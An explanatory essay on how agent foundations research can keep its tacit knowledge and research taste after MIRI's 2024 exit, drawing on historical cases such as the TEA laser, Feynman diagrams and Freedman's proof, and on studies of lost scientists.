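# Preserving tacit knowledge in agent foundations research after MIRI's exit

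## What agent foundations researchers know, and what MIRI's exit put at risk

Agent foundations is a small branch of AI alignment research, the field that tries to give advanced AI systems goals that are acceptable to people. Its researchers use mathematics and philosophy to work out what an agent is, how an agent could reason reliably about its surroundings and itself, and what would keep a very capable agent from doing harm. For about a decade their main employer was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team at the end of June 2024. The theorems stayed online, but much of the researchers' other knowledge, especially about which problems are worth a year of work, was mostly in their heads. Newcomers now have to learn it through forum posts, conferences, a course and a few mentoring programs.

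A typical question in agent foundations is how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent itself. The standard theory of rational choice doesn't address this. In that theory, an agent has a list of possible actions, a probability P(o | a) for each outcome o given each action a, and a utility U(o) for each outcome. It picks the action with the largest sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes. The theory treats the agent as separate from the world it is reasoning about, as a chess player is separate from the board.

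But an AI system running on a computer is part of the world it models. A complete model of that world would have to include the computer, and therefore the model, and therefore the model of the model. Worse, an agent that knows its own program may be able to deduce which action it will take. If it deduces that it will take a, then P(o | b), the chance of some outcome if it takes b instead, depends on an event that it has proved will not happen. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent can "prove" that b leads to ruin or to paradise. An agent inside the world can also rewrite its own code or build a successor, and the formula doesn't help it judge a successor cleverer than itself. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both then at MIRI, gathered puzzles of this kind in a series of posts called *Embedded Agency*.

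Researchers hope that work on such puzzles will lead to safe AI, but the route is long, and nobody in the field thinks it is nearly complete. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes three steps. The first is to understand agents and optimization rigorously, whatever they run on. The second is to find out which kinds of alignment are impossible and which conditions are necessary. The third is to design systems that stay safe when they reflect on and change themselves.

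### The exit

MIRI had changed course several times before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. It turned to alignment around 2003, after Yudkowsky concluded that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013, then opened a second, more engineering-heavy line of research in 2017. In December 2020, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said the 2017 research had "largely failed." MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale.

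MIRI says it ended the support because alignment research, its own and everybody else's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. By its own account, it scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned to communications and governance in 2023. Its leaders now want governments to halt frontier AI development, and they spend most of the organization's effort on persuading policymakers and the public.

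MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the agent foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others," would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set the team up and sponsored it internally. As AI capabilities advanced, they grew more pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results soon enough to matter. Senior leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funds, but decided against both. Lack of money doesn't look like the explanation, since at the end of 2024 MIRI projected reserves of $16 million, a little over two years of spending.

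Readers objected at once in the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024). One pointed out that a pause in AI development is worth having because of what researchers do with the extra time, and asked why an organization campaigning for a pause would not at least shelter the research. A MIRI staff member replied that they personally considered the research's existence a net good, but that the leadership lacked "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it. The reply is candid but does not resolve the objection, because somebody would still have to know how to do this work if governments did halt AI development.

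Another commenter drafted an open letter against the decision but dropped it after talking with the team. The commenter now thought it would be healthier for the researchers to have a place of their own than to stay in an organization that had no hope for their work. That place was slow to materialize. AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, applied for grants on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little, so the researchers kept applying individually.

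The public record of where everyone went is patchy. Demski lost his salary but kept up his research and took on students. In December 2024, Garrabrant and several co-authors published *Factored space models*, which offers an alternative to the usual causal diagrams for cases where some variables are exact functions of others. For example, an object's position in a picture is a function of the pixels. Sam Eisenstat, a logician whom MIRI lists among its researchers on reasoning and agency, worked out a theory of how minds form concepts, and Demski wrote *Condensation* to popularize it. All three are now colleagues again. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen lists them, himself and Kaarel Hänni as the first members of a group that will continue "in the spirit of" the MIRI team. The group plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers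 later.

The experts kept working, and at least some of them have an institution again. The exit did more damage to the supply of successors. A standing team trains juniors almost by accident, because they overhear arguments and watch seniors abandon ideas, and researchers living from grant to grant can't offer that.

There are also very few of them. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety, of whom eight work at agent foundations organizations, with five at Dovetail, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. It also lists ten at MIRI, which it marks as closed as a technical organization in 2024. These figures are guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, and the table omits Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat, so eight is a minimum. Arb Research gives no headcount for agent foundations, but it names eight active people,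 only some of whom belong to those organizations. It also estimates that each of several neighboring agendas has between one and ten full-time workers. Allowing for overlap, the whole field seems to have about a few dozen people, and far fewer have ten years' experience.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Tacit knowledge is what a practitioner can do or judge but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the standard account of it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. For example, people can pick a friend's face out of a thousand but can rarely say how they do it.

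Polanyi thought tacit knowledge also governed the choice of scientific problems. Plato's *Meno* poses a puzzle about inquiry: if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem to solve, and if you don't, you can't expect to recognize the answer. Scientists do find good problems, so Polanyi thought they must have some inkling of a hidden pattern before they can state it. Research taste is this ability when it works, the judgment researchers use to pick problems, definitions and lines of attack before any result shows whether they chose well.

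The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished kinds of tacit knowledge, most fully in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Some is unwritten only because its holders keep it secret, don't realize that a learner lacks it, or have never noticed that they know it. They could write it down, given time and a patient questioner. Other knowledge is hard to convey in writing. A description of how a cyclist balances won't keep a beginner upright, and people seem to learn what counts as a sensible move within a community only by living in it.

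Some knowledge in agent foundations could be written down but hasn't been. Some of it went unwritten by policy, because MIRI for years kept research private by default for fear of speeding up dangerous AI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) reports feeling burned out on highly secretive work and suspects that secrecy slowed research a good deal by cutting off feedback, though some at MIRI disagreed. Other knowledge went unwritten because nobody got round to it. Gretta Duleba, who managed MIRI's communications before moving to technical research in January 2026, now studies with John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on how minds carve the world into concepts. According to *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Wentworth has a lot of information and "thought-structures" that he has "never properly written down or explained." A few hours of his explanations give her about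 a week of material, and part of her job is to write it up.

If all of the field's tacit knowledge were like that, paying more people to do what Duleba is doing would be a cheap remedy. But if research taste is like a cyclist's balance, write-ups will preserve the arguments without the judgment that produced them, and people can learn that judgment only by spending time with experienced researchers. Nobody has settled which kind of knowledge taste is, and it may well be a mixture.

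### Results, framings and taste

A field can hand on three different things, and they don't travel equally well.

Results are theorems, definitions and arguments that are written down. The best-known one in agent foundations is probably "Logical Induction" (2016), whose primary author is Garrabrant. MIRI describes it as a highly general method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. It addresses part of the puzzle above, since an agent reasoning about its own program has to hold beliefs about computations it has not finished. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help here because it requires every provable statement to have probability 1 immediately, however long the proof.

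"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. On day n the reasoner sets a price P_n(φ), between 0 and 1, for a share that pays 1 if the sentence φ is true. Traders can buy and sell these shares using any strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast (in polynomial time). The reasoner must set prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable procedure can meet this condition. They also proved that, under this condition, each sentence's price converges to a limit and the limits together obey the laws of probability. The reasoner also learns to give each possible value of a remote digit of π a probability of about 1/10 long before it can calculate that digit, provided that the digits have no pattern a fast trader could exploit. A competent logician can check all of this from the paper alone.

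Framings, or ways of posing a problem, are harder to pass on. One example is "tiling," the study of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve some desirable property, such as a safeguard. Its older form is a problem about proof: an agent acts only on what it can prove in a formal system T, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent needs to accept that whatever T proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for sentences φ that T already proves, so the agent cannot justify trusting its successor's proofs in general.

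Demski instead asks when one intelligence can trust another. An agent avoids harmful changes to itself if it has good grounds to trust the agent it would become, so the task is to find conditions for trust. Löb's theorem applies as before, but the new question also covers a human deciding whether to rely on an AI system, and it suggests other places to look for an answer. This framing is also easy to miss. One reader of the post asked whether tiling meant something like high-fidelity copying. Demski answered that the difficulty is trust rather than copying. You can't predict in detail what something at least as intelligent as yourself will do, so you have to trust it on general principles. The misreading took only a few lines to correct because Demski, whose framing it was, was there to answer.

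Research taste comes before both. In the two years before "Logical Induction," Garrabrant and colleagues worked with narrower standards for this kind of reasoner. One required it to assign the right frequencies to sequences of sentences that look random, and another required it to respect logical relations between sentences before it could prove them. A reasoner that passes the market test meets both standards. Readers can verify this from the paper, but they won't learn from the proof why the narrower standards were worth pursuing first, or what would have been a good reason to give up.

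Agent foundations depends on such judgment more than most fields do. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes days spent reading mathematics books, pacing about and trying to state and prove theorems. The work involves no experiments, because the powerful agents in question don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for the purpose. Researchers are still working out "what mathematical objects are the right ones to be working with." Altair runs Dovetail, a small research group whose *Our research agenda* says that the problems lack well-defined success criteria and that finding definitions people come to accept is itself the problem. Altair's model is Alan Turing, who found a definition of computation good enough that later theorists could build on it without checking it against machines.

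In a long comment under Altair's post, one reader criticized this reliance. The commenter argued that most pure mathematics never finds a use, and that people remember the elegant theories that did because they make good stories. Computation, the commenter added, may have been unusually easy to formalize, and without experiments on humans or current AI models, researchers can't tell a true theory of agents from one that is merely elegant. Another reader replied that most experiments come to nothing too, and that relativity, information theory and Turing machines all started with somebody thinking hard. The critic answered that theories like these earned their standing because they later held up against observation.

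The critic has a point that matters for preservation, because untested taste might be only a fashion shared by a dozen people who worked together. A program that passed on that taste faithfully would then be preserving a fashion. Mathematics provides a partial test, since bad definitions tend to yield no theorems or absurd ones, but it can't show whether a fruitful definition describes the AI systems that companies will build.

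AI is changing which of the three is scarce. The organizers of AFFINE, which ran a training seminar in 2026, observe that AI models are getting very good at well-specified problems whose answers can be clearly checked, including technical mathematics. Demski told them that Anthropic's Claude 4.8 was past "some sort of tipping point," in that he could now just keep making progress. They conclude that finding the right questions will become the bottleneck. Their seminar teaches that skill, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning seems sound, because choosing what to prove matters more when proofs are easier to produce.

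### The channels

The canon, the posts, sequences and papers that newcomers are expected to read, reaches the most people. It is largely on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and a reader can go through all of it without speaking to a researcher. The ILIAD conferences bring newcomers and experienced people together in person for a few days. They are unconferences, which means the participants propose and lead the sessions. The Iliad Intensive is a taught course, and the same organizers run a fellowship that gives people time for their own research.

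MATS, a research nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, offers much longer contact. Its fellowships pair newcomers to AI safety with mentors for 10 to 12 weeks. Each mentor or team of mentors runs a "stream" with its own research agenda and fellows. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, says it has supported 446 researchers. MATS reports that 80 percent of the alumni who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. Agent foundations is a small part of the program, and what a fellow in that area learns depends heavily on the mentor. Wentworth has run a stream with training exercises he designed. Demski has also mentored through MATS, and before that through AI Safety Camp, where volunteers join a project under a research lead. Dovetail runs a small fellowship in which Altair supervises newcomers on mathematical problems about agents.

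AFFINE's seminar is the newest of these channels. It brought thirty participants together for a month and lists nineteen mentors, including Demski and Hänni, some of whom came for only part of it. The organizers had decided that pairing each learner with a mentor "doesn't scale well" because there are too few good mentors. So they built an app where participants could mark topics they were willing to explain, and participants mostly taught each other, often at a whiteboard. The organizers also told participants that nobody would judge them on their output or on how many concepts they mastered. Participants did not believe this at first and kept trying to guess what the organizers secretly wanted, until the organizers said outright that the aim was to look in the right sort of direction.

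Participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10, and its effect on their picture of the alignment problem at 8.6. The organizers rightly advise against reading much into these numbers, since satisfaction a month later is weak evidence of whether anyone now chooses better problems. Peer teaching is also limited, because explaining an idea is a good way to master it, but two newcomers can't teach each other judgment that neither has yet. AFFINE plans to reduce scheduled activities next time and assign each participant a mentor. Another seminar could come as early as the end of 2026, and the organizers are also planning a longer fellowship. Before that, AFFINE wants to study Wentworth's MATS program and MIRI's old workshops.

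## Earlier cases: a laser, Feynman diagrams, a topology proof and the loss of leading scientists

Other fields before agent foundations have kept much of their knowledge in a few people's heads. Sociologists, historians and economists have studied several of these fields, and some of them counted who learned what from whom. Most of the cases concern a technique or a proof rather than taste in problems, but they give some idea of how far writing can replace an expert and who suffers when experts are lost.

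### The TEA laser

A gas laser gives more power at higher pressure, but the electric discharge that energizes the gas then tends to collapse into an arc. In early 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced a laser that avoided this by using pulses too short for an arc to build up and sending the discharge across the beam instead of along it. Physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure." The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anybody who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

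*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the technique for building TEA lasers reached Britain. Harry Collins was a sociologist who later sorted tacit knowledge into kinds. A laser suited his study because it either works or doesn't, so he could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to, by asking each one for the names of others. He then wrote to every physics department in the country, looked through grant applications and searched for papers citing the original work, but found no others. He interviewed people at all seven laboratories, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

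Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that learned the technique had all visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had it. In four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, somebody had moved for a longer stay. Every laboratory that passed on the technique had built a working laser itself. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

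Some of the trouble was ordinary secrecy. The laboratories were competing, and a member of the Canadian team said that what people published was "always enough to show that you've done it" but too little for another laboratory to copy it. Visitors often got truthful answers to their questions and nothing more. In other cases the experts themselves didn't know what mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that believed this couldn't make the electrodes at all, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had made working electrodes by filing them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had made them from lengths of aluminum banister rail.

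Collins concluded that scientists who pass on a skill are members of a small culture, and that you can't separate the knowledge from the person who has it. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he still described science as "more about learning a language or culture" than about passing on separate facts. The laser case may not support so strong a conclusion, because "banister rail will do" is a short sentence that anybody could have printed. It stayed out of print because nobody knew that a reader would need it, and the reader learned it through a visit or a phone call. The study is strong evidence that learners need to be able to question an expert, but much weaker evidence that nobody can write the knowledge down.

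Even a good text didn't end the need for questions. Shortly before Collins published, a far more detailed article came out, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory trying to build a laser from it began by phoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. All this contact took up much of the experts' time. One of the laser's inventors estimated that he traveled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and said that requests for talks and conference appearances stopped his development program for that whole year.

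Delays in repeating a result can be much longer than the ones Collins found in 1971. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses its energy. Western laboratories did not manage to repeat them until the summer of 1999, about 20 years later, and Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

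But the laser and crystal cases involve apparatus, which agent foundations doesn't use. Collins admitted that he chose experimenters because their skill is easier to see, and that a new experimental field probably suited his argument unusually well. Earlier surveys had found that theorists don't think they learn much outside formal publications. Collins replied, correctly, that people can depend on a source without noticing it, but he had no evidence that theorists depend on informal sources in this way.

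### Feynman diagrams

Some of that evidence comes from Feynman diagrams, a tool for calculating on paper. The rules for using them fit on a page, so they should have spread through journals alone if any piece of theory could.

Physicists needed the diagrams for quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how charged particles act on each other by exchanging photons. To find the chance that two electrons scatter, a physicist adds up a number called an amplitude for every way it could happen, and then squares the size of the total. The electrons can exchange one photon, or two, or any number, and each exchange brings in a factor of e², where e is the electron's charge. In suitable units e² is about 1/137. The total therefore has the form

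A = e²A₁ + e⁴A₂ + e⁶A₃ + …

and the first few terms should be enough. The difficulty is that each term covers many cases. Two electrons can exchange two photons in nine different ways. In the 1930s a student who attempted only the first round of corrections in one such problem ended up with hundreds of terms, some of them several lines long.

Richard Feynman drew a small picture for each case. Straight lines stand for electrons and wavy lines for photons, and they meet at a vertex wherever an electron emits or absorbs a photon. To turn a picture into mathematics, you write down a standard factor for each line and a factor containing e for each vertex, then multiply them and integrate over all the places and times where the exchanges could happen. The pictures make it much harder to leave a case out.

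Feynman presented his diagrams to 28 theorists at an inn in Pennsylvania in the spring of 1948, and hardly anybody could follow him. *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005), drawn from the historian David Kaiser's book *Drawing Theories Apart*, shows that the confusion lasted for years. Hans Bethe, Feynman's senior colleague and a world expert in the field, kept asking him for coaching. Another theorist from the meeting had to ask Feynman to do calculations for him. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdocs exchanged increasingly detailed letters to find out why they kept getting different answers to what was supposed to be the same calculation.

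By then the instructions were in print. Freeman Dyson, a younger colleague of Feynman's, had published step-by-step rules in 1949 for drawing the diagrams and translating them into integrals. He could write them because he had talked with Feynman throughout the spring of 1948 and then driven across the country with him. That autumn Dyson moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he joined eleven other young theorists. Their new building wasn't ready, so they shared one office for much of the term, and Dyson taught them the method there. They soon left for jobs at other universities and taught it to their own students.

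Kaiser counted 114 authors who used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, between 1949 and 1954. The Princeton postdocs and the people they had trained at their new jobs submitted more than four-fifths of the articles. All but two of the other authors had dealt directly with Feynman. More than 80 percent of the 114 were still graduate students or postdocs when they began using the diagrams, and most older physicists never learned to use them.

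Departments that had nobody from the Princeton group did not adopt the diagrams. Fritz Rohrlich, one of the first physicists Dyson persuaded to use them, advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania to choose another dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody there could teach the student the method. Soviet physicists took up the diagrams at roughly the usual pace only after face-to-face workshops with Americans resumed in the mid-1950s. The Soviet case is weaker evidence that personal contact was necessary, because the Cold War also cut off much besides conversation.

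The count is also limited because nobody assigned physicists at random to a tutor or a journal, and those who cared about these calculations had good reason to go to Princeton. It also omits anyone who learned the method from Dyson's papers but never published with it in the *Physical Review*. Even so, two authors out of 114 is very few. And lack of interest can't explain why the three correspondents, who wanted to use the diagrams and had the published rules, still couldn't agree on an answer.

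Personal teaching also passed on local habits. The sociologist Bruno Latour had argued that science depends on objects such as maps and charts, which can travel without changing. Drossbucket's *Book Review* (2021) points out that Kaiser was interested in how Feynman diagrams did change as they spread. Cornell students' diagrams came to look more like one another and less like those drawn at Columbia or Chicago, because teachers adapted the diagrams to the problems they cared about.

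Physicists applied the method to many problems for which Feynman and Dyson had not designed it. Fewer than 20 percent of the articles used it for the small corrections in electrodynamics that had made it famous, and more than half applied it to nuclear particles. For those particles, the number that replaces 1/137 was somewhere between 7 and 57, so the later terms in the series grow and the sum of the first few is unreliable. Feynman warned Enrico Fermi in 1951, "Don't believe any calculation in meson theory which uses a Feynman diagram!" Young theorists still used the diagrams to picture collisions or sort reactions. Physicists found a sound basis for using such series with nuclear forces only in 1973.

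The case of Feynman diagrams is relevant to the worry that agent foundations might preserve habits that are merely fashionable. The physicists Kaiser studied learned from their teachers how to calculate and which tool to try first. That habit proved useful, but its spread through a generation of students was not evidence that it would.

### Freedman's proof

Dyson wrote out the rules for Feynman's diagrams within a year. Michael Freedman proved the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in 1981, but outsiders had no text they could learn the proof from for about forty years.

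The conjecture says that any space passing certain loose tests for being a sphere can be stretched into a sphere without tearing. The proof depends on pulling surfaces apart. Two surfaces inside a four-dimensional space can cross at several points, each of which counts as +1 or −1. The goal is to remove a +1 and a −1 together by sliding one surface. A disc stretched between the two crossings shows which way to slide it, as long as the disc doesn't cut through itself. In higher dimensions a small nudge removes any self-crossing, but in four dimensions there isn't enough room to do this.

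In the 1970s Andrew Casson proposed repairing each self-crossing with another disc. The new disc may cross itself too, so the repairs continue forever and produce an infinite tower of discs called a Casson handle. Casson showed that the handle resembles a thickened flat disc in a loose sense, but the argument needs the two to be the same shape up to stretching. Freedman proved that they are. He built most of each from identical pieces, which left gaps whose contents he couldn't describe. He then shrank each gap to a point, which turned both into the same space, and proved that the shrinking had not changed the shape of either. The general result about replacing self-crossing discs with discs that don't cross themselves is the disc embedding theorem.

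Freedman (2021), in *PC4 at Age 40*, recalls having many mental pictures but no notes when the time came to write up his proof. He had not assigned letters, even in his mind, to the spaces and maps in the argument. When he tried to explain the proof, he didn't know where to begin.

Quanta Magazine's *New Math Book Rescues Landmark Topology Proof* (2021) describes what followed. In August 1981, Freedman presented the proof over two evenings to about ten leading topologists, who found it incomprehensible. Some stayed to talk, and after two more days Robert Edwards, who had been a kind of mentor to Freedman, understood enough to test the idea. That Saturday he realized that it worked, and he then helped convince the others. Edwards also refereed the paper, writing a page of dense notes for every page of the manuscript. When the journal pressed him, he replied that the proof was right but that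 he couldn't produce a proper report any time soon. The journal printed what was essentially an outline in 1982.

This was enough for the experts. Ray writes in *Flächen in 4-dimensionalen Räumen* that mathematicians in the 1980s learned the details in seminars and conversations and wrote little down. A 1990 book by Freedman and Frank Quinn assumed background that almost no reader had. Other topologists used the theorem as a black box, assuming it was true and proving new results from it. Fewer young people chose to work on the proof, and Freedman says eventually nobody under 40 knew it.

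Quanta's claim that mathematicians might have lost the proof forever is probably a little strong. Kirby's *Freedman's Hard Decomposition Theorem* lists several earlier treatments of the strangest step, including a good sketch from the early 1980s and a generalization from 1984. But a newcomer could not have learned the whole argument from the written record, and some mathematicians had begun to doubt that the proof was right.

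Peter Teichner, who had learned the proof from Freedman in the early 1990s, worked with Matthias Kreck to preserve it. In 2013 they persuaded Freedman to explain it again, over a semester, to about 50 young mathematicians. Freedman spoke twice a week by live video from Santa Barbara to Bonn, and the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics kept recordings. Stefan Behrens led the effort to turn the talks into notes. In 2016 Behrens, Mark Powell and others lectured from the notes and filled in more details. Five years later they had a book of almost 500 pages by twenty authors. While writing it, the group found errors in Freedman's original paper and a gap in the proof of a key result in the 1990 book. *The 4-dimensional disc embedding theorem and dual spheres* (Powell, Ray and Teichner, 2020) closed the gap.

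So Freedman had to remain available until the lectures, 32 years after he finished the proof, and he was still around after forty. Edwards was too. In November 2021 Edwards wrote down, on two sheets of paper, the argument that had convinced him on August 29, 1981, and Kirby wrote it up. Teichner already knew the proof, so a rescue without Freedman might have been possible. In that case the critical period was the first decade or so, when Freedman taught at least one person who would still be working thirty years later. But Teichner went back to Freedman instead of relying on his own memory, which seems wise.

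The rescuers had other advantages. Teichner had an institute that could gather students and a group of younger people willing to spend years on exposition. Because a proof either works or has a gap, they could also find what they had failed to understand and fix it. Other theorems depended on this one, which gave them a reason to do the work.

The book seems to work as a textbook. A seminar listed on HU Berlin's *Wintersemester 2021/2022* page went through it chapter by chapter. *Topological 4-Manifolds*, by Kosanović, Orson and colleagues, outlines the proof in four summer-school lectures and covers open problems in a fifth. Several of the book's contributors have used what they learned to prove new results.

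It is less clear that a text could have passed on the judgment behind the proof. Kirby recalls that Edwards thought of studying Casson handles from the outside, while Freedman chose to explore the inside. That choice led to the proof, but a reader who follows every step won't learn how Freedman knew to make it. Personal contact may again be part of the explanation. Over pizza after a meeting in autumn 1980, Edwards happened to sketch on a napkin an old argument about an odd space. Freedman had drawn the same space a few weeks earlier, at the boundary of his own construction, without recognizing it. The conversation convinced him that the conjecture was probably true.

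This is one case, and people tell it because it ended well. Cases in which everybody forgot a proof are harder to find, because no mathematicians rescued it and could be interviewed about it.

### Deaths and dismissals

Economists have tried to measure the effect of losing experts across many cases. They study sudden deaths and political purges because these change who works with whom for reasons unrelated to the survivors' talent. Simply comparing people who work with brilliant colleagues to people who don't would be misleading, because brilliant people choose each other.

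Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, started from 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States and picked out 112 who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. They followed 5,267 pairs, each consisting of a dead star and a surviving coauthor on a medical school faculty. They matched each coauthor with a similar scientist whose own star collaborator had lived. The estimated effect is then

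(after − before, for coauthors of stars who died) − (after − before, for the matched coauthors)

where each figure is the scientist's yearly output of papers, with more weight for papers in influential journals. Subtracting the second change removes whatever would have happened anyway, such as the usual slowing down with age.

Coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The drop became statistically clear only after three or four years, which suggests that grief was not the main cause. As a check, the economists repeated the analysis on the matched scientists' collaborators, using invented dates of death, and found no effect.

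Azoulay and colleagues then looked for what the coauthors had lost. Coauthors of well-connected or well-funded stars did not clearly suffer more than others, as would be expected if stars mattered because they could steer grants and introductions. Those who worked on the topics closest to the star's had an estimated drop of 12.2 percent, while working at the same institution made essentially no difference. They conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. They admit that the evidence is indirect, and the sample was too small to show firmly that the effect varied with closeness of topic. They also studied established faculty rather than students, so their 5 to 8 percent estimate doesn't measure the loss of a mentor.

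The best evidence on how the loss of leading scientists affects students comes from Germany. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants, and most university professors were civil servants. Within two years German universities lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors (18.3 percent), who had produced almost half of the whole group's citation-weighted output. Göttingen lost ten of its seventeen, and when the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert how mathematics there was doing, Hilbert replied, "There is really none any more." Berlin lost five of thirteen, while many departments lost nobody.

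In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used records of 690 students who took a doctorate in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. He measured how much the dismissals changed the average quality of each department's faculty, judged by citations. He then compared how students fared before and after 1933 in departments that had lost faculty and departments that hadn't. This comparison largely removes the effect of policies that hit all universities alike.

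A fall of one standard deviation in faculty quality, roughly a typical difference between departments, cut a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by about 13 percentage points (the average was 24 percent). The chance of ever becoming a full professor fell by about 10 points (average 19 percent), and the chance that anyone would ever cite the student's mathematical papers fell by 16 points (average 30 percent). Times Higher Education reported that the students of highly cited professors did worst.

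These effects are large, but we can't tell from them what good professors gave their students. It may have been taste, technique or a helpful letter of recommendation. The students also lost almost all contact with the dismissed professors, because most of the professors left Germany almost at once and continuing to supervise a student unofficially was extremely difficult.

In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of the local department mattered a great deal to doctoral students but did not affect professors' productivity. Professors depended on their coauthors, wherever those coauthors worked. This fits Azoulay and colleagues' finding about location. Established researchers can draw on a network across institutions, which beginners don't have yet.

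This evidence does not show that a whole field suffers when it loses its leaders. Azoulay and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that when one circle of researchers shrinks, another may slowly replace it. In 2019, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and a new coauthor tested this by comparing the small subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had been active before dying early with similar subfields whose stars lived. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield, but people who had never worked with the star published more. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders appear to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still active.

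So a field can benefit even when the survivors suffer, at least in biomedicine. The outsiders there were trained scientists with laboratories and salaries, and they could move into a neighboring subfield as soon as it looked open. Agent foundations has perhaps a few dozen people, and no comparable group in neighboring fields is ready to move in.

### A field whose experts are still working

The researchers who left MIRI are alive and reachable, and several have continued to publish. If they resemble Waldinger's professors, losing a shared office should do little harm to their own work, provided that they can pay their bills and keep talking to each other. The people who would have learned from them are most at risk, and are most like Waldinger's students. A newcomer today can at least write to Demski or watch a recorded talk, but can't easily find an office like the one in Princeton, where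 several people worked on the same thing all day. The damage would also be hard to see, because nobody counts the people who would have become researchers if the field had trained them.

Dyson's example is the most encouraging of these cases. He spent a few months in close conversation with Feynman and then taught a group of others, and within six years they and their students accounted for most of the published work. If that is typical, a few very thorough apprenticeships could do more for agent foundations than many short introductions. But Dyson's pupils went on to university jobs where they had students of their own. Agent foundations has few such jobs, so even an excellent apprentice may have nobody to teach.

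The teacher's experience also matters. In the laser study, people who had the details but had never built a laser could not pass on the skill. Similarly, someone who has never done agent foundations research may write a good guide to a theorem, but is less likely to give good advice on when to abandon one.

Freedman's proof survived thirty years of neglect, but tacit knowledge in agent foundations may not last as long. The people who rescued the proof could check Freedman's memory against the mathematics, whereas nobody can check a recollection of why a team dropped one definition for another. Freedman himself warns that his account of those years may omit things or put them in the wrong order, because he is relying on 40-year-old memories with no notes from the time. Researchers who left MIRI in 2024 can still say why they gave up particular approaches, though their answers will get less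 reliable every year. AI models may well take over much of the work of filling gaps in proofs, but they can't recover reasons that nobody recorded.

Recording all of those reasons would let newcomers consult them and reject the bad ones. If part of MIRI's taste was fashion, newcomers might do better without it, as the outsiders in biomedicine did. But the greater danger is training that rewards students for agreeing with their teachers, and the field can avoid that without discarding any of the reasons.

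It is harder to tell whether tacit knowledge has been passed on in agent foundations than in any of these fields. Collins could see whether a laser worked, and the topologists could find the gap in a proof. Even the three confused correspondents knew something was wrong, because their answers differed. In agent foundations, a student who has picked up good taste and one who has only picked up the vocabulary may look alike for years. A program meant to pass on taste therefore first needs a way to tell them apart.

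## Two attempts to measure research taste

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models and has mentored MATS fellows, thinks people mostly learn research taste rather than being born with it. In 2025 he compared learning it to training a neural network. A researcher's intuition starts out poor and improves with examples, but examples arrive slowly. Researchers can often tell within hours or days whether an experiment was a good idea, but it takes months or years to learn whether a project was worth choosing. As a result, they get good at designing experiments well before they get good at picking projects. Nanda also warns that they tend to feel sure of their taste long before they should.

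Nanda's main remedy is a mentor, who can comment on a decision before its results are known. He tells students to guess what their mentor will say before they ask, and to examine closely any answer that surprises them. He also tells them to repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask what they have missed.

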